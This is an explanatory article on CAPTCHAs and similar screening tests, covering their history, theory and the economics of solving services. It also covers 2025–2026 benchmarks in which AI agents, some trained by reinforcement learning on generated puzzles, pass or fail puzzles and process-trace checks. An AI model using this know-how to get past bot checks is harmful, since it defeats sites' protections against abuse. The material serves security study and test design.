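# When AI systems can answer the questions meant to keep machines out

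## What screening questions are and what they assume

A screening test is a check that a website, survey company, employer or exam board uses to admit people and stop software, or to admit only people who can do a task unaided. The most familiar one is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that a program generates and marks, and that its designers intend to be easy for people and hard for software. For example, a site may show nine photographs to someone signing up for a free email account, and open the account only if they correctly pick out the ones that contain a bridge.

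The email company observes only a set of correct clicks. From these it infers that a person is present, that this person looked at the photographs, and that passing many times would be expensive for anyone. The last inference matters most, because a single unwanted account does little harm. *Protecting Websites with Reading-Based CAPTCHAs*, a paper by Baird and Luk from the early years of such tests, lists free accounts that spammers open in bulk and auction sellers who rate themselves thousands of times. Baird and Luk observe that a site can tolerate such acts from individuals now and then, but not from programs that repeat them endlessly. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes the premise as economic: find a task that a person can do at little cost but that is expensive to do with a program.

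Each inference can fail while the others hold. Yahoo put a distorted-word puzzle on its sign-up page in 2001, but abuse of its free accounts kept growing. Robinson (2002), in *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, reports the view of Udi Manber, then Yahoo's chief scientist, that some of the companies behind the abuse were using people who spent hours a day opening accounts. One person could solve hundreds of puzzles in a day. On that account, people were present and did the work themselves, but passing many times was still cheap enough to be worthwhile. Businesses known as solver services later began passing CAPTCHAs for a fee, using hired people, software or both. In a relay, a real person passes the test on a machine's behalf but is gone by the time the machine uses the account.

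The oldest worry is that software will solve the puzzle by itself, but for a long time this worry was a narrow one. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told Robinson that writing a program to beat any one of these puzzles was probably feasible but a waste of effort, since a simple change to the puzzle would defeat it. Language models weaken that defence because developers don't build them for one puzzle. A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next from a very large body of text, and nowadays usually images too. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. An agent is a language model that operates a browser or other software by itself to complete a task, repeatedly taking in the page, choosing a click or some typing, and taking in the result.

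Agents do not always pass. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, relays an account of a Claude model so capable that its maker, Anthropic, restricts access to it. When the model had to pick the odd one out from a set of shapes, it went over the same images repeatedly, expressed doubt about its conclusions, and took so long that the puzzle expired. A single transcript cannot show how often this happens, and pass rates (the share of attempts that a test accepts) vary widely between puzzles.

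### The families of test

CAPTCHAs take many forms besides the photograph grid. Gimpy, an early one from Carnegie Mellon University, showed seven distorted, overlapping words, and the visitor had to type any three. Others play spoken words over background noise or have the visitor drag a puzzle piece into place.

A registration quiz screens users similarly, but with plain-text questions. For example, a gardening forum might require newcomers to add four and three, or name the colour of a ripe lemon, before they can post. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the web standards body W3C, points out that a site needs a vast stock of such questions, or some way of varying them, to keep programs from collecting the answers.

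Identity quizzes draw on personal records. A bank may read a caller four street names and ask her to pick the one she used to live on, which it knows from her credit file. This separates the customer from everyone else, human or machine, but only as long as nobody else has seen the file.

Survey companies use attention checks, items with a known right answer, to catch careless or automated respondents. A typical one appears in the middle of a long grid of opinion questions and reads "select 'somewhat disagree' on this line". Companies first used these checks to catch bored people who clicked straight down the page. A program that ticks boxes at random will usually fail too, but one that can read the instruction can pass by following it.

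The oldest approach is the Turing test, which Alan Turing described in 1950. A human judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. Turing predicted that within about fifty years an average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. Robinson, writing when the fifty years were up, concluded that Turing had been wrong at least about the timing. A CAPTCHA adapts the test by making a computer the judge, which makes it practical to run millions of times a day.

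Employers and schools rely on interviews and take-home tasks. For example, a software firm might send a candidate a programming exercise to finish over the weekend, then discuss it with him on a video call. The content of the answer matters here because the firm wants to know whether the candidate can program.

Finally, invisible checks score the visitor's browser, account and behaviour without posing a question. According to lecture notes from Rutgers University, Google's version examines cookies, the visitor's network address, how smoothly the mouse moves and speeds up, when and where the visitor clicks, and what the visitor does on the page before and after clicking. These checks rely on the process trace, which is the record of how someone produced an answer, and on whatever the site's supplier already knows about the visitor's machine.

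Some sites no longer try to tell people from machines and only try to slow down programs that open many pages. Rijo describes Anubis, a tool from January 2025 that makes each visitor's browser solve a small computational problem before the page loads. The delay barely matters to someone opening one page, but it adds up for a program opening a million.

### From distorted text to background scores

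The first CAPTCHA predates the term. In 1997 AltaVista, an early search engine, let anyone submit a web page to its index, and people who wanted higher rankings wrote programs that submitted thousands of pages. Andrei Broder and colleagues at Digital Equipment's research laboratory added an image of distorted characters for visitors to retype. Broder told Robinson that spurious entries immediately fell by 95%.

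In September 2000 Manber told computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon about programs that were posing as people in Yahoo's chat rooms to advertise products. Manuel Blum, his student Luis von Ahn and their colleagues there responded with a set of puzzles and the acronym CAPTCHA, for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. The word is older than the group's formal paper of 2003, to which some histories date it. Baird and Luk cite a project page from November 2000 that has the name in its title, and KDnuggets' *Bot administers automated Turing Test* (2001) already uses it for the test on Yahoo's sign-up page.

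Yahoo chose an easier puzzle than Gimpy, with a single distorted word. Malik and his colleague Greg Mori soon had a program that solved it 83% of the time, partly by exploiting the fact that every answer was a real word. Baird and a colleague at the Palo Alto Research Center then designed BaffleText, which used pronounceable non-words and masked parts of the letters with random shapes. Mori and Malik's program could not solve it. But W3C notes that as text-reading software improved, designers distorted the characters more severely, until even people with good eyesight could not read them reliably.

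Von Ahn's next project, reCAPTCHA, put the effort people spent on these tests to use. From 2007 it showed each visitor two words, one with a known answer and one from a scanned book that software had failed to read. The first word tested the visitor, and the visitor's reading of the second helped to digitise the book. Google bought the service in 2009. Shet (2014) announced a new version in *Are you a robot?* and reported that AI could solve the most difficult distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Google replaced the text with a tick-box labelled "I'm not a robot" and software that analysed the visitor's behaviour before, during and after the click. Visitors got a puzzle only if this analysis was inconclusive, and the puzzles now used pictures, such as choosing all the photographs of cats.

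By 2018 about half of users were passing with a single click, according to *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018). The version Liu announced removed the click. It runs in the background and returns a score, and the site's owner decides how to use it. According to Rijo, scores range from 0 to 1, with values near 1 indicating a probable person, and most sites set the threshold at 0.5. A visitor who scores below it might have to enter a code sent to a phone. Other suppliers also adopted background checks. When Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, launched its own in 2022, it reported that the average time visitors spent on a challenge had dropped from 32 seconds to about one.

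In the twenty years after AltaVista, websites moved from identifying humans by what they can do to identifying them by their browsers and habits. Most people no longer have to solve a puzzle, but the site's owner gets a score from an outside supplier and cannot easily check how it was calculated.

The latest step concerns AI agents. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a service that sorts visitors into bots, people and AI agents and lets a site's owner set rules for each. A shop may want to admit an agent that is buying shoes for a customer. If an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent, the shop can require a human to scan a QR code, a square barcode, with a phone's camera. Zhen says the aim is to make automated fraud uneconomic, which was also the aim of earlier tests. A scan shows that somebody has a phone to hand, and the site infers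 from this that a person is present, as sites did from correct answers about photographs of bridges.

### A person, or a person without help

People who discuss screening tests often treat two aims as one: telling a person from a machine, and telling an unaided person from one who is using a machine.

The email company has the first aim. Suppose a man cannot make out the photographs, so he shows them to a language model and clicks where it tells him to. The company is wrong to infer that he did the work himself, but it has lost almost nothing, because a real customer still spent some time opening one account. The software firm, by contrast, already knows that its candidate exists, but if a model wrote his program, the firm has learned nothing about him from the weekend exercise.

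A remedy for one problem can therefore be useless against the other. Checking passports at the door of an exam hall establishes who is sitting the exam but doesn't stop a candidate from using a phone inside. A credential that proves its holder is a real person would keep automated accounts off a forum but wouldn't stop the holder from pasting in a model's answers. Surveys need both kinds of protection, because a respondent who copies each question into a chatbot and pastes back the reply is a real person and may pass every attention check, but the opinions in the data are not hers.

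Agents make even the first aim harder to state. When a woman tells an agent to book her a train ticket, the customer is real but isn't at the keyboard. Whether the railway should count this as a person or a machine depends on what it wants to prevent or protect. If it wants to prevent bulk buying, one ticket for one traveller is harmless, whether she or the agent buys it. If the site sells advertising and needs people to see its pages, the agent is no use to it.

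### Who gets in by mistake and who is kept out

A screening test can fail by admitting a machine, which is a false acceptance, or by turning away a person, which is a false rejection. For tests with the second aim, a false acceptance occurs when an aided candidate passes, and a false rejection occurs when the examiner accuses an honest one.

How much a given error rate matters depends on the mix of people and machines taking the test. A test might wrongly admit 5% of machines and wrongly refuse 5% of people. If 9,000 people and 1,000 machines try to sign up, the site admits 8,550 people and 50 machines, and turns 450 people away. If 1,000 people and 9,000 machines try, it admits 950 people and 450 machines, so nearly a third of the new accounts are fake even though the test's error rates haven't changed.

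A background score makes the trade-off between the two errors explicit. An owner who raises the line from 0.5 to 0.7 will admit fewer machines and refuse more people. Puzzles involve the same trade-off, less visibly. The images on BaffleText's public trial site ranged from some that ordinary text-reading software could manage to some that most people would get wrong, and the useful ones lay in between. Baird and Luk suggested matching difficulty to the occasion, with a hard puzzle for opening an account, which people do rarely, and an easy one for sending a message. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep puzzles easy. Manber held back the full seven-word Gimpy at Yahoo because he feared it would deter too many real customers.

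Even people with no particular difficulty fail these puzzles. The Bureau of Internet Accessibility cites a Stanford study from 2010 in which three people given the same image CAPTCHA agreed on the answer only 71% of the time, so at least one of them must have been wrong the other 29%. Those puzzles are long out of date, but the idea that people find CAPTCHAs easy was an assumption from the start.

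False rejections affect some groups more than others. Blind people cannot do a picture puzzle, and a text description of the image, the usual remedy on the web, would also give software the answer. Dyslexic people struggle with warped letters. Deaf people cannot use the audio version, and W3C describes an early one at Hotmail that none of four testers with good hearing could understand. Some people with learning disabilities cannot solve sums or word puzzles. Most CAPTCHAs have also relied on English, so a visitor who reads Arabic or Thai may not recognise the distorted letters or have the keys to type them. W3C's point about older people concerns fingerprint checks, because some people's prints become too faint with age for a sensor to read.

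Invisible checks should help all these groups because they involve no task, and W3C welcomes them for that reason, but in practice they help only partly. Many disabled people navigate with a keyboard instead of a mouse, and W3C reports that doing this, or blocking cookies, could make the tick-box version of reCAPTCHA show a traditional puzzle. Some people who then chose the audio alternative got no puzzle, only a message that their computer might be sending automated queries. In its guidance, the New Zealand Government tells its agencies to avoid CAPTCHAs where they can.

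## Theory: when a question can separate people from software

The Carnegie Mellon group that coined the word CAPTCHA also gave the first rigorous account of what such a test has to do. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) concede that nobody can prove that software will never pass a test that people pass, since the human brain is, in their view, a program that passes it. They therefore borrow a method from cryptography. Cryptographers cannot prove that factoring very large numbers is hard, but they assume that it is, and then show that anyone who could break a particular code could also factor such numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues use unsolved AI problems in place of factoring.

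### The 2003 definition

A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a fraction α of people each pass it more than a fraction β of the time, and if any program that passes it more than a fraction η of the time could be used to solve a hard AI problem. An AI problem here is a set of questions that some people can answer correctly. It counts as hard if no existing program can answer enough of the questions correctly in a set time, and if AI researchers agree that writing one that could would be difficult.

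Suppose a puzzle has α = 0.9, β = 0.8 and η = 0.01. Then at least 90% of people pass it more than 80% of the time, and anyone who writes a program that passes more than 1% of the time has made an advance in AI. The other 10% of people could fail every time and the puzzle would still meet the definition. Von Ahn and colleagues give the example of colour-blind people, who may do badly on a test that uses colour.

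They also require the test's code to be public, so that the only secret is the random choice the program makes for each visitor. This rules out a test that draws paragraphs from a secret book, because someone who got hold of the book could pass without any advance in AI. Finally, they require that a program be able to produce both the puzzles and their answers.

Passing a distorted-word test consists of reading distorted words, so the puzzle is directly linked to the AI problem. Other designs need a proof of that link, and the proof may guarantee little. MATCHA, one of the group's own designs, shows a picture beside a distorted picture and asks whether they match. A program that passes MATCHA can help to identify a distorted picture by comparing it with every picture in the stock, after which one of the reported matches is chosen at random. With N pictures in the stock and a pass rate of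 η, the choice is right with a probability of at least η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)). For 1,000 pictures, a pass rate of 99% guarantees a success rate of only about 5%, and guaranteeing 83% would take a pass rate of 99.99%. As far as the proof goes, software could make the test useless while the AI problem behind it stayed mostly unsolved.

Von Ahn and colleagues call this a win-win. Either programs can't solve the puzzle, and sites can use it to tell people from software, or someone writes a program that can, and has solved a useful AI problem. They expected precise public statements of such problems to speed up research, as had happened with chess, and they cite Malik and Mori's program for solving Yahoo's word puzzle as an early example. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) offers newer evidence that work on such puzzles can advance AI. Training a small model on computer-generated spatial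 puzzles raised its score on questions about videos of real rooms from 50.5% to 60.4%.

The two wins go to different parties. Progress in machine vision does not help a forum with 10,000 new spam accounts. Von Ahn and colleagues answer that the forum can switch to another puzzle, and that a new program cannot change the results of tests visitors took before it existed. Encryption is more vulnerable in this respect, because someone who copied a secret message years ago can read it once the code is broken. But accounts that programs open after they break the puzzle and before the forum switches remain open until someone finds them. Switching also requires a supply of unsolved problems that people find easy, and the group reports that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually.

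Breaking a CAPTCHA doesn't always solve a broader AI problem. Malik and Mori's program took a shortcut by relying on the puzzle's use of real words, and there was no proof that a program able to pass Yahoo's puzzle could read other kinds of distorted text. Hired workers can also break a CAPTCHA without solving any AI problem, and the definition of a CAPTCHA doesn't cover them.

### Why the puzzles wear out

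A site with millions of visitors has to use programs to create and grade its puzzles. Developers who want to train a model also need a large supply of questions with known answers and a way to score attempts.

*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a puzzle's stored answer and marking program can be used to train a model to solve such puzzles. The team produced 50,000 puzzles of 20 types, each with a stored answer. A script turned each answer into clicks and keystrokes, carried them out in a browser and took a screenshot before every step, which gave a worked example for a model to imitate. The model then tried puzzles itself through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, in this case from the page's own marking program. Imitation raised a small model's score from 11.4% to 70.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 71.7%.

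Part of this improvement came from learning to submit answers, not from seeing the puzzles better. Before training, the model averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit automatically, but no more than 0.5% on any of the other sixteen, mostly because it didn't press the submit button. Other groups have had similar results from generated puzzles, though. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used about 150,000 worked examples to raise a larger model's score from roughly 30% to over 80% on new puzzles of the seven types it was trained on. *CaptchaMind* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 82.9% on eight types with 16,000 generated puzzles.

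All these researchers controlled the generator. An attacker usually doesn't, because commercial suppliers keep their code private, even though the 2003 definition requires it to be public. The attacker has to build an imitation and hope that training on it carries over to the real puzzles. Chen and colleagues in effect did this when they modelled their seven types on puzzles in commercial use and tested their trained model on 26 real-world variants. It improved substantially overall, but unevenly. Training carries over much less to puzzles of a very different kind. When Ding and colleagues gave the same trained model their spatial puzzles, it solved 1.6% of them. They also raised another small model from 1.6% to 33.1% by training it on their own generator's output. A new type of puzzle can therefore hold off solvers for a while, but the generator built to produce it can also produce training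 data for the next solver.

Chong's *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) states this as a general rule: if someone can label a task at scale, developers will inevitably be able to train a model to do it. The rule applies to Chong's own proposal, which draws large letters out of small keyboard characters. None of the models Chong tried read any of 500 such puzzles correctly. But a freely available software library draws each puzzle in about a hundredth of a second from a string of letters that is also the answer, so labelled examples can be produced at scale.

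If no program could produce the answers to a test, no program could mark it. The designer therefore needs a task that software can set but cannot do. In 2003, software could easily distort a word but had difficulty reading the result. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted a text-based equivalent, partly for the sake of blind visitors, but could not find one. Programs were about as good at understanding text as at writing it, so if one program could write the questions, another could answer them.

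### How much one pass tells a site

Passing a puzzle that people solve more often than software does is still some evidence that a visitor is a person. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of the two pass rates. Ding and colleagues measured pass rates of 94.1% for people and 74.1% for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 125 spatial puzzles solved by clicking and dragging.

Suppose 1,000 people and 1,000 copies of this model try to open accounts, and the site admits 941 people and 741 machines. The probability that an admitted visitor is a person is then 941 in 1,682, or about 56%, up from 50% before the test. An even split is plausible for a busy site. Rijo cites Cloudflare figures showing that automated programs made 57.4% of all requests for web pages in the week to 5 June 2026, although requests are not the same as visitors and some of those programs are harmless.

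Von Ahn and colleagues proposed repeating the test when the gap is narrow. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring it to pass twice reduces its chance to 1%. They proved that enough repetition can widen any gap as much as the designer wants, provided that the site allows some failures and each attempt is independent of the last. The table applies this to the spatial puzzles. The top two rows show measured pass rates, and the others are calculated assuming independence.

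| What the site requires | People who pass | Copies of the model that pass | Chance that a visitor who passes is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One puzzle | 94.1% | 74.1% | 56% |
| Three versions of the same puzzle | 84.8% | 58.4% | 59% |
| Three different puzzles | 83% | 41% | 67% |
| 33 different puzzles, at most four failures | 96% | 5% | 95% |

Requiring three passes on the same kind of puzzle turns away about 15% of people and adds only three percentage points of confidence. If the model's attempts had been independent, it would have passed all three 41% of the time (0.741³). It passed more often because it solves some kinds of puzzle in every version and repeatedly fails others. Three puzzles of different kinds would separate people from the model better, but reaching 95% confidence would take 33 of them. People averaged about 33 seconds per puzzle, so opening an account would take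 about 18 minutes.

The 84.8% for people is the share of puzzles that all three human players solved. The players were three of the researchers, who had not helped to build the puzzles, and each played all 125 in a different version. Nobody played three versions of the same puzzle, so the figure does not directly measure how often one person would solve all three. One person's failures might cluster as the model's do, in which case fewer than 15% of people would fail. Even so, people cannot solve all three versions more often than they solve one, which they did 94.1% of the time. At that rate, the chance that a successful visitor is a person would still be only about 62%. Ordinary visitors may also do worse than AI researchers.

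These calculations assume that every machine runs the best model at a medium level of effort. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2% of one set of the puzzles, which would lower the chance that a single pass came from a person to about 53%. The best model that anyone can download solved 32.0%, which would put that chance at about 75%. Which solver a site faces depends largely on how much its attackers are willing to pay.

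### What a pass costs an attacker

If an attempt costs c and a share p of attempts pass, someone who can retry without limit pays c/p per pass on average. At one cent per attempt, a pass costs 2.5 cents if 40% of attempts pass and 20 cents if 5% do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, estimated these costs for GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, on 18 types of puzzle. Each pass cost less than 10 cents on the types that models solved easily, and ten to a hundred times as much on the six hardest. They concluded that solving those six types automatically was not worthwhile on a large scale.

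An attacker doesn't have to use a model, though, and will take the cheapest route. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices of seven solver services, which range from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand puzzles, or at most half a cent each. If a service accepts a puzzle at that price, it matters little whether using a language model to pass it would cost ten cents or ten dollars. According to *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), services that employ people have kept their prices steady at $1 to $4 per thousand, and a puzzle's complexity is irrelevant once it is relayed to one of their workers.

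The prices are so low because the work needs no training and anyone with an internet connection can do it. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied the trade as customers of eight services and as workers on two. Pay had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to about $0.75 in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Most of the services got 86% to 89% of answers right, with a median wait of 14 seconds. One owner told them that half his revenue was profit. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) reports more recent pay of 26 cents per thousand text puzzles and $1 per thousand image puzzles, based on a service's own statistics. Nobody knows precisely how big the business is. Ousat and colleagues cite an estimate of between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year.

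A harder puzzle can raise the ceiling somewhat, because it also takes workers longer. When Microsoft began asking visitors to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs, one solving service took five weeks to add the puzzle to its list and charged $4 per thousand, twice its usual rate. Its workers took 39 seconds per puzzle instead of 17. But real visitors also have to spend the extra time, and the harder puzzle added only a fifth of a cent to the cost of an account.

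Whether a fraction of a cent is enough to deter an attacker depends on what the attacker gains. Motoyama and colleagues worked this out for spam advertising medicines. Each message earned its sender roughly $0.00001, so at $1 per thousand puzzles a new email account paid for itself after about 100 messages. They warn that the revenue figure comes from a single study of a somewhat different kind of spam. Still, the calculation shows that even a test that is cheap to beat deters people whose accounts earn almost nothing, and that the email company can use the price per puzzle to work out how quickly it must shut down the rest. At $5 per thousand, the company would have 500 messages in which to notice.

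In 2010 Motoyama and colleagues thought that hired people had largely displaced software for solving these puzzles. They supposed that a program for one new puzzle cost $10,000 to write and passed 30% of the time. It would need over 65 million attempts to become cheaper than labour at 50 cents per thousand, and the site would have changed the puzzle long before then. This calculation no longer holds for general models, because their users pay only for each attempt. The price of hired labour still sets a ceiling on what it costs to get a puzzle solved, and models lower that ceiling only where they are cheaper.

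Sites can also limit retries. Wang, Zhu and colleagues give the chance of at least one pass in k independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that passes 40% of the time still gets through 78% of the time when the site allows three attempts. If a model that fails all three can return as a new visitor for free, the average cost per pass is still c/p, because the attacker pays only for the attempts made. The limit raises that cost only when returning requires an expense, such as a new network address or phone number. If each new address or number costs s, the cost per pass becomes c/p + s/(1 − (1 − p)^k).

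If every fresh start costs five cents and allows three attempts at one cent each, the 40% solver's cost per pass rises from 2.5 cents to about 9, and the 5% solver's from 20 cents to about 55. The cost of a hired worker who charges 0.3 cents and is right 88% of the time rises from a third of a cent to just over five cents, with nearly all of the increase coming from the address or phone number needed for a fresh start. Limits therefore raise the cost of every route, but add the most to the cost of unreliable software. Some forums in 2010 blocked a network address after five to seven failures. Frequent failures also exposed software, because site owners who saw their overall pass rate change over several days knew to change the puzzle.

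The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but the spatial puzzles showed that this is untrue when one solver keeps getting the same kind of puzzle. A model that never solves that kind gains nothing from a second or third try, and neither does a person who cannot see the picture. A strict limit shuts out that person as well as the model.

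## Benchmark experiments: visual and interactive puzzles

To judge how strongly a pass suggests that a visitor is human, a site's owner needs pass rates for both software and people. Most published rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score different models in the same way. For CAPTCHAs, researchers typically rebuild common types of puzzle on their own page, let each model try them in a browser, and count the answers that the page accepts. Some also have people try the same puzzles, which gives a human baseline. Without one, a low score for models is hard to interpret, because the puzzles may stop most people too.

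### Older puzzles and the first general solvers

By 2023 software had caught up with people on many older puzzles. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people solved the types then in use and compared the results with published attacks. According to *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, people in that comparison were right 50% to 85% of the time and software 85% to 100%, on the types with figures for both. If half of a site's visitors are programs and each group scores at the middle of its range, a visitor who answers correctly has about a 42% chance of being a person, so passing the test is slight evidence that the visitor is a program.

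However, the people and the programs did not attempt the same puzzles side by side. The software's scores came from earlier papers on attacks, and a program that beats one type of puzzle may be useless against another. The 2025 benchmarks tested whether a single general system could solve many types.

Luo, Li and colleagues published *Open CaptchaWorld* in May 2025. Its puzzles include adding up dice, finding a path and rotating one picture to match another. The best agent solved 40.0% of them and people solved 93.3%. Ding and colleagues point out that agents on this benchmark could choose among labelled elements in the page's code, so they didn't have to find the right spot in a picture. The 40% may therefore overstate their ability.

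In August 2025, Teoh, Lin and colleagues presented Halligan in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-Hard?* Halligan is an agent designed to solve visual CAPTCHAs in general, built around a model that takes in both images and text. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types. The two scores are not comparable because the puzzles differed, but Halligan's weakens the old argument that a site can always defend itself by changing its puzzle. Switching among those 26 types protects a site much less against Halligan than against a program built for only one type.

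An average over many puzzle types can hide large differences between them, though. In *COGNITION*, for instance, the cost of a pass varied widely by type. Training has since raised pass rates on conventional types to over 80% in experiments by Chen and colleagues and in *CaptchaMind*, but none of their fifteen types requires understanding a three-dimensional scene.

Two designs from 2026 tried to exploit abilities that this training had left out. *Spatial CAPTCHA*, by Kharlamova, He and colleagues, tests whether users can tell, for example, which cube a flat paper net folds into or what a person in a scene can see. Ding and colleagues describe a wide gap between people and models on it, but object that its questions are multiple-choice, so a model can guess or rule out options. With four options, a blind guess is right one time in four, so a site would have to ask four questions in a row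 to let through fewer than 1% of guessers.

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, by Liu, Luo and colleagues, has 27 types of puzzle. Several of them use animation or require clicks at the right moment, and models rarely pass. Ding and colleagues object that an agent usually receives a page as a series of still screenshots, which cannot convey the motion. A site's owner may not care why agents fail, but the reason affects how long the puzzle will last. If agents fail only because they aren't shown the movement, a developer could fix that by changing what the agent receives, without improving the model.

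### HLL: clutter, difficulty and the process trace

Most of these benchmarks presented a puzzle on an uncluttered page and checked only the final answer. *HLL* (Humanity's Last Line of Verification), published by Song, Su and colleagues in June 2026, varied both conditions.

The benchmark has ten types of puzzle. In the simplest, the visitor types a short distorted code. In two others, the visitor drags a slider to line it up with a gap or drags a jigsaw piece into place in a picture. Three more involve choosing the patch that completes an image, picking out all the photographs of some category, and solving a sum or a small logic problem. In another two, the visitor clicks on icons or on objects in a photograph in a stated order. In the last two, the visitor swaps misplaced tiles to restore a picture or rearranges pieces on a small board until five are in a row.

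Song and colleagues tested eight models on these puzzles. Each model received the page, chose an action, received the result and continued until it submitted an answer or ran out of steps, attempts or time (20 minutes per puzzle). The researchers then repeated the experiment under three harder conditions, and the table shows the results for the five strongest models. Only five puzzle types had a hard variant and only eight had a version that checked the process trace, so the figures in brackets give each model's score on clean pages for those same types.

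| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Hard variants | Valid trace also required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% (97.8%) | 23.8% (88.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% (73.7%) | 45.0% (71.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% (79.2%) | 26.3% (65.8%) |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% (47.0%) | 11.3% (51.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% (32.6%) | 5.0% (29.6%) |

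The other three models averaged between 9% and 20% on clean pages, and solved almost nothing but distorted text, sliders, jigsaws and logic problems.

Even on clean pages, results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 96% on eight of the ten types, but only 55.5% on clicking icons in order and 63.0% on the board. GPT-5.4 solved 98% of the category puzzles but only 25% of the icon sequences. Across all eight models, average scores were highest on distorted text (84.8%) and lowest on icon sequences (21.0%). A site would gain more protection from using a harder type of puzzle than from its attackers using the second-best model instead of the best.

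Song and colleagues sorted the failures by where they arose. Weaker models misread the text or the pictures. Mid-level models often identified the right target but clicked or dragged to the wrong place. The strongest models mostly failed when they had to keep track of a sequence, such as which icons they had already clicked.

The cluttered pages surrounded the puzzle with ordinary web content or decoy buttons. This lowered most models' scores by around ten percentage points, but GPT-5.4's average did not fall. With clutter, its score rose from 68.5% to 100% on the sliders and fell from 61.5% to 26.0% on the board. Clutter should not make a slider easier, so chance probably accounts for some of these changes. Song and colleagues do not state how many puzzles each percentage is based on, so it is unwise to read much into a difference of a few points.

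The drop on the hard variants is too large for that explanation. On the same five types, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.8% to 62.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 73.7% to 24.0%. To make the puzzles harder, Song and colleagues shrank the slider's handle and narrowed the margin for error, and put the jigsaw's gap where the picture had little contrast. They also blurred the decoy patches and added more of them, scrambled two pairs of tiles instead of one, and chose photographs in which the object was distant or atypical.

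All of these changes could also make the puzzles harder for people. HLL has no human baseline, so the number of people the hard variants would block is unknown. If people's scores fell by as much as the models' did, the changes would draw complaints without helping the site tell people from machines. Designers of distorted text had already run into this problem.

The last column of the table concerns the process trace, a record of how the model reached its answer. For eight types, the page kept this record and accepted a right answer only if the record satisfied certain rules, which varied with the puzzle. For instance, a dragged piece had to travel across the page without jumping, and clicks could not all land in exactly the same position relative to their targets. Tiles could move only by legal swaps, and the model could not keep repeating the same wrong selection.

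Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8% under these rules, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was well behind when only answers counted, came first with 45.0%. The effect differed sharply between puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 restored the tiles correctly 96.5% of the time on a clean page, but never in a way that satisfied the rules. On the board, its score fell only from 63.0% to 60.25%.

Song and colleagues take this as evidence that producing a valid process is an ability separate from finding the answer. That may be right, but the experiment does not separate the model from the tool that carries out its decisions. An agent issues a command, and other software turns it into movements on the page. The tool that Ding and colleagues used to train their small model, for example, has a single command for dragging the cursor to a given point. If the agents in HLL had something similar, some of their drags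 may have failed because of how the tool executed them. The tool is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since all eight models ran in the same environment and their ranking still changed.

HLL did not test people, so it does not show how well they would do under such rules. Experiments that compare the traces of people and models on cognitive tasks address this more directly. Someone who moves a slider with the keyboard, as many disabled people do, might leave no continuous drag and fail the check, even though it should admit them. The benchmark also uses its own rules, and Song and colleagues say they did not try to reproduce the full bot detection of commercial suppliers, which draws on much more than clicks. The score of 23.8% therefore shows that requiring a plausible process can stop a model that knows the answer, but it does not estimate how often that model would get past a real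 site.

### TuringSpace: puzzles about space and action

The models in HLL were out of date by November 2026, when Ding and colleagues published *TuringSpace*, which reports results for their successors. *TuringSpace* also addresses the objections to earlier spatial and moving puzzles more directly than any other benchmark. The player has to click and drag instead of choosing from a list, and every clue appears in a screenshot, so an agent that works from still images can see them all.

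A coding agent, Claude Code, wrote a small program for each of the 125 tasks, and each program can generate any number of puzzles. Ding and colleagues ran every program 100 times to check that the puzzles displayed properly and had a solution, and that random clicking almost never solved them. They then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play each task once and checked its moves for ways to pass without understanding the scene. Two of the researchers also played each task to confirm that it was easy for a person.

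Sixteen models then attempted three versions of every task, with up to 50 steps and one submission per puzzle. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%, and no other model reached 50%. Agents specialised for operating software did worst, solving at most 3.5%, even though two of them had trained on common CAPTCHAs.

The tasks fall into five groups of 25. The table gives an example from each group, along with the scores of people and the two best models.

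| Type of task | Example | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in a scene | Tap the toys directly behind a cylinder | 97.3% | 72.0% | 62.7% |
| Mental transformation | Mark where the holes will be when a punched, folded sheet is opened | 92.0% | 85.3% | 74.7% |
| Manipulation with feedback | Straighten a crooked photograph | 93.3% | 85.3% | 64.0% |
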